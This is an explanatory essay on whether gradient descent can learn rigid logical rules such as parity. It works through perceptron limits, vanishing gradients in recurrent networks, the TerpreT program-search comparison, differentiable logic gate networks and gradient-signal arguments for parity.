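# Can gradient descent reach rigid logical rules? The objection, and what language models show

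## The objection and the terms it needs

Developers use gradient descent to train almost all modern neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. It improves a network by making a very long series of small corrections to the numbers inside it. The objection is that this procedure should not be able to find rules of logic and arithmetic, because they are exact and a version with one symbol out of place can be useless. This challenges the hope that a search by small corrections can find explanations of how neural networks work, and the hope that language models can learn to reason through several steps.

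### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula that turns numbers representing an input, such as a sentence or an image, into numbers representing an answer. It does this through a series of layers that multiply and add. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

The Cold Takes post *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* explains training with a much smaller model, a straight line that predicts y from x and has two parameters, a and b. Each pair of values, such as a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, gives a different candidate model. Training searches the candidates for one with a low loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For the line, the loss is the squared error, which is the gap between the true y and the predicted y, multiplied by itself.

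Suppose the line is y = ax + b, the only data point has x = 2 and y = 10, and the parameters start at a = 1 and b = 0. The prediction is 2, the gap is 8 and the loss is 64. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, here −32 for a and −16 for b, so the loss falls when either one grows, and twice as fast for a. Gradient descent updates both parameters at once by subtracting a small multiple of each one's slope, for instance 0.01 times the slope. So a becomes 1.32 and b becomes 0.16, the prediction rises to 2.8, and the loss drops to 51.84. The procedure then recomputes the slopes and takes another step. A straight line doesn't need these steps, since a formula gives the best a and b directly, but no such formula exists for a deep network (one with many layers), so training one has to rely on them.

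The slopes describe only how the loss responds to very small changes. A far better setting has no influence on the next step unless the loss already slopes towards it. For the same reason, the outputs have to vary by degrees during training. A network that sorts inputs into "yes" and "no" puts out a probability, so that the loss falls a little when the right answer becomes a little more probable. A language model's loss likewise falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next in the text.

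### The argument

In *Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC* (Banburski and Alford, 2021), a talk at MIT in February 2021, Andrzej Banburski remarked that "it is difficult to learn solid rules with the gradient descent". His examples were checking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and addition, which networks of the time got right only within the range of numbers they had trained on. He was describing results and did not offer a general argument for why gradient descent should have this difficulty.

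Something closer to an argument came up in an interview about explaining neural networks. In an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 31 October 2023, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the host Dwarkesh Patel doubted that anyone could find an explanation like the laws of physics on "some smooth evolutionary surface" by climbing uphill. Christiano, who then headed the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe, restated the worry and said that he sympathised with it. Explanations often have a "rigid, logical structure", in which simple and precise things govern a complicated system and "nearby simple things just don't work". Neither man set the argument out in steps. Written as premises, it runs:

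1. A logical rule is exact. It fixes the right answer for every input, and altering any part of it gives a different rule.
2. Near variants of a logical rule fail. They do little or no better than guessing.
3. Gradient descent moves by small steps that lower the loss, so it can approach a rule only through near variants that are already partly right.
4. Therefore gradient descent cannot arrive at a logical rule, except by luck.

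The premise about partly right variants has some formal support. For one family of artificial data, the Cantor distributions, *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019) proves that if shallow networks (those with few layers) cannot get measurably below 50% error, then gradient-based training of a deep network fails with high probability, even when the deep network could represent the data perfectly. In this result, a shallow network that does better than chance corresponds to a partly right variant.

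*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) extends the idea beyond that family, under technical assumptions. It defines failure as the loss staying very close to its starting value after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is a severe failure, since any successful run must move the loss away from its starting value. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) describes the same condition as gradient descent being "stuck" on its first step. These theorems make the third premise credible, but they apply to a rule only if its rough versions score at chance, which has to be checked for each rule.

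### A direction, a parity and a majority vote

Some things a search might look for inside a network, such as feature directions, are not rigid. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a feature direction is a direction in that space that tracks one property of the input, such as whether a person is standing in front of a camera. If a search finds a direction 10 degrees away from the right one, that direction still picks up cos 10°, or 98.5%, of the signal, ignoring interference from other features. At 30 degrees it picks up 87%, and at 60 degrees half. At a right angle it picks up none, but a small turn toward the right direction increases the signal, so the search still has a slope to follow.

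Parity is the rule that outputs whether an odd or even number of chosen bits are 1. A version that ignores one of those bits gives the right answer when that bit is 0 and the wrong answer when it is 1. With random bits, each case occurs half the time, so the version agrees with the true rule on 50% of inputs, which is chance, however many of the other bits it handles correctly.

A majority vote is also an exact rule, but it behaves quite differently. A version that ignores one of 101 random bits and breaks ties at random is still right about 96% of the time. The sensitivity of a rule on a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The counts in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) imply that a single bit can change a majority of 101 only when the vote is 51 to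 50, which happens on about 16% of inputs. The ignored bit is on the winning side in about half of these, or about 8% of all inputs. These are the only inputs on which the other 100 bits tie, and the random tie-break gets half of them wrong, so the error is about 4%.

The contrast becomes sharper when the altered version ignores more than one bit:

| Bits that the version uses, out of 101 | Majority: inputs answered correctly | Parity: inputs answered correctly |
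|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 50% |
| 51 | 75% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 50% |
| 101 | 100% | 100% |

A learner that predicts a majority vote from a single bit does better than guessing, and each further pair of bits improves its score. Adding just one bit to an odd number of bits doesn't help, because it makes ties possible. A learner that predicts parity does no better than guessing until it uses every bit.

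A rule is called rigid here if slightly altered versions of it do little or no better than guessing. Parity is rigid and majority is not, although both are exact and take one line to state. Exactness therefore does not imply rigidity, and the first premise does not in general imply the second. The objection can still be made, but only about rigid rules.

### Expressible, approachable, reachable

Even in its narrower form, the objection combines three questions. The first is whether the rule is expressible, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters computes it. A single hand-built network can answer this. The second is whether near-solutions score better than guessing, which can be answered by scoring altered versions of the rule, as in the table. The third is whether the rule is reachable, meaning that gradient descent arrives at a setting that computes it from an ordinary start,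 with feasible data and computing power. Only training runs, or a theorem about training, can show this.

Parity is a rule that a transformer can compute but that training may not find. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built one by hand that computes parity, but they found that training did not lead to their solution in practice. Kövér and colleagues offer a geometric reason. They prove that, once inputs are long enough, almost every randomly chosen transformer has some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The settings that compute parity at every length therefore have zero volume in parameter space, and a random start almost surely misses them.

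Gradient descent can sometimes reach a rule even when its exact solutions have zero volume. In the line-fitting example above, the exact solutions are the pairs with 2a + b = 10, which form a line with no area in the plane of a and b. A random start almost surely misses this line, but gradient descent moves straight to it because the loss slopes that way. That example is easier than parity, since settings close to the line already predict almost correctly. The theorem also applies to the trivial rule "output the first bit", because the proof concerns inputs that grow without limit. Transformers in the same paper learned that rule reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem does not apply to majority, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority's solutions fill a positive volume.

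Their training runs are the more direct evidence on which rules training can reach. The trained transformers learned majority and failed on parity. However, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), a mathematical study with experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, reports that some runs did learn parity. Whether training can reach a rule can thus depend on input length as well as the rule's form. It can also depend on how long training continues. Some networks first memorise the training answers and only much later jump to correct answers on unseen cases, a pattern researchers call grokking, so a run that ends early may understate what training can reach.

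### Two meanings of "near"

In the premises, "near" can mean near in wording or near in parameters. The rules "A and B" and "A or B" differ by one word. They agree on two of the four possible inputs, where A and B are both true or both false, so using "and" in place of "or" gives the right answer 50% of the time. If "near" means near in wording, then "or" is a rigid rule whose neighbour fails.

A single network unit can compute either rule. It adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, and compares the sum with a threshold, which is a parameter. With a threshold of 1.5 it fires only when both inputs are 1, which is "and". With a threshold of 0.5 it fires when at least one input is 1, which is "or". The output can be made a probability that changes smoothly around the threshold, using the standard S-shaped function with a steepness of 4. For the two input pairs on which the rules disagree, the probability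 of "yes" is then 12% at a threshold of 1.5, 50% at 1.0 and 88% at 0.5. Gradient descent can therefore move gradually from one rule to the other, and the loss falls along the way. A more general technique, relaxation, replaces a discrete choice with a weighted mixture of the options, such as 70% "and" and 30% "or", so that gradients exist and training can shift the weights.

Gradient descent moves only between neighbours in parameter space. Evidence that a rule fails when someone changes a word in it does not show that the loss is flat around the parameters that implement the rule. An argument that uses "near" in one sense in its second premise and in the other sense in its third does not prove its conclusion.

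But the two senses seem to coincide when a transformer computes parity over long inputs. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer's output depends on many bits of a long input, tiny random changes to its parameters usually give a very different and much less sensitive function. Such transformers sit at isolated points in parameter space. In the experiments, the effect of small random changes grew steadily with input length for parity, while for majority it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Hahn and Rofin note that their theorems describe the shape of the loss, not the course of training, hold in the limit of very long inputs, and cover transformers that read the whole input at once. Most language models read from left to right, and the proof leaves open whether they face the same limits.

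Some close variants of parity do better than chance. A variant that is wrong only when the first ten bits are all 1 is right 99.9% of the time. It doesn't help a learner, because anything that computes it already computes parity on almost all inputs. The objection therefore depends on the claim that no variant easier to reach than the full rule does better than guessing, which is more specific than the claim that near variants fail.

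### What depends on the answer

The objection threatens the search for explanations of neural networks. The Alignment Research Center hopes to find heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproven arguments, drawn from a network's weights (its parameters), for why it behaves as it does. Its post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes searching for the explanation in parallel with training the network. If training proceeds by small random changes, a good explanation at one step should need only a similarly small change to remain good at the next. A rigid explanation might not allow that, since a small change in the network may leave no small way to repair the old explanation. The post conjectures that this search is tractable, but offers neither a proof nor a clear counterexample. In the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano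 (2026) still argues that good explanations might always exist and also "be efficiently discoverable".

The objection affects how to interpret a language model's correct answers. A model that solves a logic problem may have learned the rule, or it may rely on a shortcut, a statistical cue that gives right answers on the training distribution (the kind of data the model trained on) without following the rule. If rigid rules really were out of reach, shortcuts would be the likelier explanation for any success on problems that require them, and we should expect models to fail on unfamiliar problems, as Banburski described for addition. It also matters whether the model writes intermediate steps. In single-pass reasoning, the model answers without writing any, so one pass through the network has to apply the whole rule. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer,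 and each step may require only a small and much less rigid rule.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Christiano replied that the same objection would apply to GPT-4 learning to reason logically, since its training also searched a continuous space. To the extent that networks do learn rigid rules, there must be ways to embed discrete structure in such a space, perhaps very inefficiently, and a search for explanations could use them too. He hoped that the two searches would be about equally difficult. The fact that networks learn some logic does not establish this, because an explanation of a rule could still be much harder to find than the rule itself. Christiano acknowledged that people have a strong intuition that explanations are harder to find, and he described his own reasons for doubting it as "pretty conjectural".

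## Early doubts and the first programs trained by gradient descent, 1969–2017

Doubts about whether neural networks can follow exact rules began decades before language models. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, AI researchers at MIT, raised a famous one in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron is a network with a single layer of trainable weights. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

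### What a perceptron cannot compute

No perceptron can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and is therefore parity on two bits. To compute XOR, a perceptron must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so its threshold cannot be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

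Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons that add up the outputs of detectors, each of which depends on at most k of the n input bits. They proved that such a perceptron cannot compute parity unless some detector depends on all n bits. Reordering the bits doesn't change their parity, so the perceptron's sum, averaged over every ordering, still falls on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of 1s. As the number of 1s goes from 0 to n, parity changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

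This result concerns only what a perceptron can express. Adding one more layer lets a network compute XOR. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third subtracts the second's output from the first's. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuition that networks with more layers would be no more useful. Researchers later proved lower bounds on how hard it is for networks that can express parity to learn it.

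### Does systematic thought need symbols?

In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different doubt in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionism is the project of modelling the mind with neural networks. They started from the observation that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A theory on which the mind manipulates symbols explains this easily. Both thoughts contain the same symbols in different places, and the content of the whole depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged, according to a definition of theirs quoted in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*. A network of units and connections doesn't guarantee systematicity, because training could give it one of the two thoughts without the other.

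*Systematicity redux* restates the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of how the mind is organised. If it explains systematicity by building a symbol system out of units, it offers no alternative to the symbolic theory. A network that happens to behave systematically after training would not meet the challenge, which is to explain why systematicity has to occur.

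Paul Smolensky, another cognitive scientist, replied that a network can encode structure without containing separate symbols. His method gives each role and each person a list of numbers, multiplies each role's list by the list for the person who fills it, and adds the results. Suppose (1, 1) stands for the lover, (1, −1) for the beloved, (2, 0) for John and (0, 2) for Mary. "John loves Mary" then becomes two rows of numbers. The first is John plus Mary, or (2, 2), and the second is John minus Mary, or (2, −2). Half the sum of the rows is (2, 0), so John is the lover, and half their difference is (0, 2), so Mary is the beloved. For "Mary loves John" the rows are (2, 2) and (−2, 2), and the same two operations give Mary as the lover and John as the beloved.

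Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John is not physically present anywhere in these rows, so a symbol for John cannot influence what the network does next. They added that a network need not use such an encoding. Several researchers built networks that they thought met the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these networks did. Smolensky's construction establishes that a network can express structured thoughts, but he chose the numbers by hand, so it does not show whether training by gradient descent would find them.

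The argument still has defenders, including Walid Saba, who uses it in a post for Communications of the ACM to conclude that nobody can ever explain a neural network. He points out that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give a neuron the same output, so the output doesn't reveal the parts that produced it. This is true if the output is all you have, but someone explaining a trained network also has the weights and can record every input. Likewise, anyone who knows the role vectors can separate Smolensky's rows exactly into their parts.

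Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, takes the opposite view, that language models combine both kinds of processing. She points partly to the S-shaped function that many networks apply to each unit's total input. Its output varies smoothly near the middle and stays close to 0 or 1 at either end, so a network can learn to behave almost discretely where this helps. However, the more a unit behaves like a switch, the weaker the training signal that passes back through it, because that signal is multiplied by the function's slope. For the standard S-shaped function, the slope equals the output times one minus the output, which is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.01 when the output is 0.99.

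### Storing a bit makes the gradient vanish

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, proved that a version of this conflict arises in recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a state that it carries from each step to the next. In their test task, the network had to sort sequences into two classes. Only the first few items determined the class. The rest were random noise, and the network had to answer at the end. It therefore had to store one bit until the sequence ended, without letting the noise erase it.

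A single neuron can store a bit. At each step its new state is w × tanh(old state) + input, where w is a trainable weight and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When no input arrives, the state drifts towards zero if w is 1 or less, and the bit is lost. If w is above 1, the state settles at one of two resting values, one positive and one negative, and its sign stores the bit. With w = 2, the resting values are about 1.92 and −1.92, and no series of inputs smaller than 0.53 in magnitude, however long, can push the state from one sign to the other.

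To learn what it should store, the network needs to know how a small change in its early state would have altered its final answer. Calculus gives the effect of one step as w × (1 − tanh²(state)), which is about 0.17 at the resting values for w = 2. The effect over many steps is the product of the effects of the single steps. After 20 steps it is 0.17 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 3 parts in 10 million billion. The same calculation for other weights shows the trade-off:

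| Weight w | Noise per step that can never flip the bit | Effect of a small change after 1 step | Effect after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | below 0.08 | 0.62 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | below 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 3 | below 1.30 | 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |

Both columns have the same cause. Each step shrinks any departure from the resting value, so the bit survives noise. The gradient measures how much an earlier departure changes later values, so it also shrinks with each step.

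Bengio and colleagues proved this for networks of any size that store information in hyperbolic attractors, which are resting patterns that the state returns to after small disturbances. If a step of the network stretches small differences, noise can grow until the state ends up in the wrong pattern. If every step shrinks them, bounded noise does no harm, but the derivative of the current state with respect to the early state falls to zero over time. With many units, the one-step effects are matrices and the gradient depends on their product, as *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* explains.

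The slope for each weight is a sum of contributions from every past step. When the contributions from distant steps vanish, recent steps dominate the sum. The gradient then doesn't reflect that a change in the weights might have put the network in a better state many steps earlier. Bengio and colleagues describe a network with one part that detects an event and another that remembers it. Before the memory works, the detector gets little training signal because its output hardly affects the final answer. Once the memory works, the signal vanishes as it passes back through the memory.

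Their experiments agree with the theory. Training the single neuron was very unlikely to succeed when the noise was large or the starting weight small, and extremely difficult when sequences were long. Standard gradient descent also failed to train a network with two units and seven parameters to compute parity, but two other methods succeeded. One was simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse setting. It solved all the problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods. The second replaced the smooth units with hard switches and passed back an invented error signal that does not fade.

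This is a proved form of the objection, though the mechanism is different. Unlike parity, the storage task provides information about how to improve, but that information weakens as it passes back through earlier time steps. The paper claims only that gradient descent becomes less efficient as the interval grows. It also reports that starting with short sequences quickly brought the network to the right region for both the storage task and parity.

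Later network designs avoid the conditions of the theorem. The long short-term memory network, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, carries a stored number from step to step and changes it only by adding to it. Each step therefore multiplies the training signal by a factor close to 1, and the signal doesn't shrink. But the stored number has no resting value to return to after a disturbance, so the network has to learn to keep noise out of it. A transformer connects each word directly to earlier words, so its training signal doesn't have to travel back through every word in between.

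### Training a logic gate

Hard switches have no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. Relaxation replaces the switch with a weighted mixture of its options, which gradient descent can train. Suppose a gate has to learn XOR from its four possible inputs, and can choose between AND, OR and XOR. Each option has a trainable score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into three weights that add up to 100%. The gate's output is the weighted average of the three options' outputs. After training, a last step rounds the mixture to a single option.

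With equal scores, each option has a weight of a third. For the inputs 0 and 0 all three options give 0, which is right. When exactly one input is 1, OR and XOR give 1, so the output is two thirds where the target is 1. When both inputs are 1, AND and OR give 1, so the output is again two thirds, but here the target is 0. Take as the loss the sum, over the four inputs, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The slope of this loss is then +1 for AND's score, 0 for OR's and −1 for XOR's. Subtracting the slopes from the scores, and repeating this once, gives:

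| | AND | OR | XOR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.91 |
| After one step | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.60 |
| After two steps | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.33 |

Rounding keeps the option with the largest weight and discards the others. Here it produces an exact XOR gate, and the loss falls to zero. Rounding does harm when training stops at a blend that scores fairly well but contains no option that works well alone.

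A slope can exist and still be too small to guide training. In a circuit, the inputs to a gate may be uncertain. For inputs that are 1 with probabilities a and b, relaxed XOR gives a + b − 2ab, and its slope with respect to b is 1 − 2a. If a is 0.5, the slope is zero and b receives no training signal. In a chain of XOR gates, which computes parity, these factors multiply. If ten other bits each have a probability of 0.3, the slope for the remaining bit is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Relaxed parity is therefore nearly flat until most of its inputs are close to certain.

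### Networks with a trainable memory

From 2014, researchers used relaxation to train networks that could carry out whole procedures. The Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind introduced that year, joins a neural network to a table of memory cells. It reads a weighted mixture of all the cells, rather than one cell at a time as an ordinary computer does, so gradient descent can adjust how much it reads from each. After training to copy sequences of up to 20 items, it copied sequences of 50 almost perfectly. At 120 items it copied most of the sequence but made mistakes such as repeating an item and shifting the rest by one place.

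The Neural GPU, by Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, repeatedly applies the same small set of operations across a grid of numbers. It learned to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best trained versions made no errors in tests on numbers of 2,000 bits. This was real progress on the limitation that Banburski described, but only some training runs generalised so well, and Kaiser and Sutskever had to search widely over training settings to find them. In a 2016 follow-up, Eric Price, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever reported that a model with near-perfect results on 100-digit decimal multiplication could still fail on 2 × 2 when many zeros preceded each 2. Random test numbers almost never contain such patterns, so a high score on them did not prove that the model had learned the rule.

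These systems also did not produce programs that a person could read. Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) observe in *TerpreT* that the learned procedure stays hidden inside a neural network that chooses the operations, and an observer can only infer it from what the system does on particular inputs. They add that the developers of two related systems needed many random restarts and a careful search over training settings.

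### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

Gaunt and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, wanted to use gradient descent to produce readable source code and to compare it with older ways of searching for programs. They built TerpreT, a language in which a programmer describes a simple machine once and leaves its program blank. Four search methods then look for the missing program, using the same description and the same examples of inputs and outputs: gradient descent, linear programming, a constraint solver called Z3, and Sketch, a program-writing system also based on constraint solving. Gaunt and colleagues knew of no earlier comparison of this kind. A constraint solver works directly with the discrete choices and eliminates combinations that contradict the examples.

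TerpreT relaxes the whole machine so that gradient descent can train it. Each blank, such as which instruction to run or which memory cell to read, becomes a set of weights. The values the machine computes become probabilities, and training raises the probability of the correct outputs. To keep the computation manageable, TerpreT treats the inputs to each operation as independent, which loses information. If one cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 and a second cell is a copy of it, their XOR is certainly 0, but the relaxed machine gives 0 a probability of only 50%.

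The comparison covered twelve tasks on four kinds of machine, with between 5 and 16 examples for each task. Six of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Gradient descent: successful runs at the best settings | Z3: time to solve | Sketch: time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the bits on a tape | 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Subtract 1 from a binary number | 25% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Add three bits with a logic circuit | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
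| Look up an item in an array | 50% | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| Subtract 1 from every item in an array | 5% | not within 4 hours | 559 s |
| Look up an item in a linked list | 0% | not within 4 hours | 5,493 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks and Z3 solved eight. Gradient descent solved six at least once, and a single run on those took between about one and fourteen minutes. Gaunt and colleagues gave gradient descent up to 2,400 runs per task, across 120 combinations of training settings, whereas Sketch and Z3 each had a single run without tuning.

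The logic circuits are the most telling failures because their solutions are so small. The three-bit adder needs only five gates, yet none of the 2,400 runs found a solution. Another 2,400 runs, each allowed five times as long, produced three successes. The longer runs succeeded once on a circuit that swaps two bits when a third is 1.

To find out why gradient descent fails, Gaunt and colleagues designed a problem that a person can solve at a glance. Bits are arranged in a ring. The first is 0, and each pair of neighbours must have even parity, meaning they must be equal, so every bit must be 0. A constraint solver finds this solution easily by passing the known value along the ring. Gradient descent starts with a random probability for each unknown bit and adjusts all the probabilities at once.

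Gradient descent can get stuck when a group of neighbouring bits settles on 1. Consider a stretch of the ring where the probabilities of being 1 are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0. Each bit at 0.5 lies between a neighbour at 0 and a neighbour at 1. The two constraints pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so the slopes cancel. The bits at 1 have no slope either, because the softmax is flat at its extremes. Every slope is zero although the answer is wrong. Gaunt and colleagues prove that a ring of K bits has at least 2^((K−1)/2) such arrangements, which is about three billion for 64 bits.

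A proof that such traps exist doesn't show that training falls into them, so they also measured how often runs reached the solution:

| Bits in the ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With added techniques, best settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| With added techniques, average over settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

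The added techniques included random noise in the gradients and a bonus for staying undecided early in training. The 80% at 64 bits came from one unusual combination of settings, under which the random start made almost no difference. No combination worked at 128 bits.

This failure matters for the objection because it shows that training may not reach the solution even when near-solutions score well. The problem isn't rigid in the way that parity of many bits is. If a group of bits has wrongly settled on 1, only the two constraints at its edges fail, so with 64 bits the answer still satisfies 62 of the 64 constraints. Gradient descent stops at such partly right answers.

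Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more parts than the circuit needed. When Gaunt and colleagues used it to build a NAND gate (true unless both inputs are 1) from the minimum two gates and two wires, 36% of runs succeeded. With a third gate and a third wire, 60% did. Spare gates and wires also made the three-bit adder easier to learn, and the unneeded gates could be deleted afterwards. Extra parts usually slow a constraint solver down, since they add combinations to rule out, but they can give gradient descent a way around points where it would otherwise get stuck. Gaunt and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why an earlier system, in which a neural network chose the operations, had reportedly solved problems that theirs could not.

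The TerpreT paper concluded that gradient descent is the inferior method when the whole task is to search for a program that fits a few examples. It predicted that machine learning would do better with a lot of data and other information about the task, such as a plain-language description. Large language models are trained under conditions much closer to the latter, with enormous networks and vast amounts of text. TerpreT's results are therefore good evidence about searching for a minimal program, but much weaker evidence about what a language model can learn.

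### Circuits with thousands of trained gates

Later work used relaxation to train logic gate networks with far more capacity. In 2022 Felix Petersen and colleagues published *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, which describes networks whose units are all gates with two inputs. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 possible gates. Training adjusts the weights of a mixture of all 16 in each unit, as in the XOR example, and afterwards each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The finished network is fast because it contains only logic gates. It classified more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core, with about 98% accuracy.

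Petersen and colleagues reported that rounding reduced accuracy on the digits by less than 0.1%, because most units had already settled on one gate. Other design choices made the problem easier than TerpreT's. The connections between gates were random and fixed, so training only had to choose the gates. The network had tens of thousands of gates and didn't need to be a minimal circuit. Each digit was assigned a group of output gates, and the network chose the digit whose group gave the most 1s. As in a majority vote, one wrong gate among hundreds seldom changes the result. So although the network consists of exact rules, its task tolerates small errors in them.

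Researchers at Google applied the method in 2025 to a task with an exact answer, the Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell's next state depends on its current state and its eight neighbours. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The researchers trained one small circuit of gates and used a copy of it in every cell. After rounding, the circuit reproduced the rule without error, and familiar patterns appeared on larger grids, including gliders, which travel across the grid.

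This success depended on complete data and a rule that could be learned gradually. A cell and its neighbours have only 512 possible arrangements, and the training data included all of them, so the circuit did not have to generalise to unseen cases. The Game of Life is also exact but not rigid, in that a partly correct circuit can still get most cases right. The next state is "dead" in 372 of the 512 arrangements, so a circuit that always outputs "dead" is right 73% of the time. A circuit that gets everything right except the survival of live cells with two live neighbours is correct on 484 arrangements, or 95%. Gradient descent could therefore improve the circuit case by case, because each additional correct case reduced the error.

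## Parity and the rules that give gradient descent no signal, from 2017

Gradient descent had almost no slope to follow in a long chain of relaxed XOR gates, though a different circuit might have avoided the problem. A short proof published in 2017 covers networks of any design or size that gradient descent trains to find an unknown parity.

### A smooth path to an exact rule

Gradient descent can reach an exact rule when the loss slopes smoothly down to it. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a 1, the parity of some chosen bits is their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are 1s and −1 when an odd number are. Suppose a model outputs t times the right answer, where t is its only parameter. Its loss, the squared error, is (1 − t)². At t = 0 the model outputs 0 on every input, which is no better than guessing, and the loss is 1. The loss falls to 0.25 at t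 = 0.5 and to zero at t = 1. Its slope, −2(1 − t), is negative whenever t is below 1, so gradient descent moves t steadily toward the exact rule, even when that rule is the parity of a thousand bits.

This example works because the right parity is already built into the model. A real network can change in a huge number of directions, and the difficulty in training is finding one that brings its outputs closer to the right parity.

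Gradient descent also needs a training target with a slope. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of inputs has none, because it changes only when an answer flips. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) replaces it with an estimate of accuracy over all possible inputs, which has a slope and is calculated from the network's parameters without sampling. Training small networks on this estimate for a toy task often gave better accuracy than training on the usual loss. It would not help with parity, because every incomplete version of the rule has 50% accuracy.

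### Why the slope is almost the same for every parity

Let p(x) be the network's output on input x, h(x) the right answer, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes when one particular weight grows. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope with respect to that weight is the average of (p − h) × g over all inputs, which equals the average of p × g minus the average of h × g. The slope depends on which parity the network should learn only through the average of h × g, which is the correlation between the rule and g.

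Two different parities have zero correlation because their product is the parity of the bits that only one of them uses, which averages to zero over random inputs. The 2^d parities of d bits therefore behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². This is Parseval's identity, a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

With two bits there are four parities: the constant +1 (which uses no bits), the first bit, the second bit, and their product. Let g be 1 when both bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with each parity is 1/4. The squares of the four correlations add up to 1/4, which is also the average of g².

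Since the total is fixed, the average squared correlation is the average of g² divided by 2^d. For 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the average squared correlation is about one billionth of the average of g². Taking the square root gives a typical correlation of about 1/33,000 of the typical size of g. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so a larger or deeper one has the same problem. A network could have a stronger signal for a few of the parities, but this would leave even less for the others.

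Training usually estimates the slope from a batch of random examples, which adds sampling error. With B examples, the error is about 1/√B times the size of g. For a typical parity of 30 bits, the signal is as large as the error only when the batch contains about a billion examples, which is about the number of possible inputs.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved this for any family of rules that have zero correlation with one another, and for common classification losses as well as squared error. They also trained networks with one hidden layer on randomly chosen parities. The layer had ten units per input bit, enough to express any of the parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs grew longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

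Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute their failures to gradients that contain too little information, whereas in TerpreT's ring of bits gradient descent stopped at partly right answers. They found the same problem in a task with only a few small images per example. Each image showed a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One part of the network scored the images and another combined the scores. Training on the label alone worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also used the correct slope of every image, the network learned within 2,500 steps. So training can fail on a parity of only three things if the network must learn to recognise them from the parity alone.

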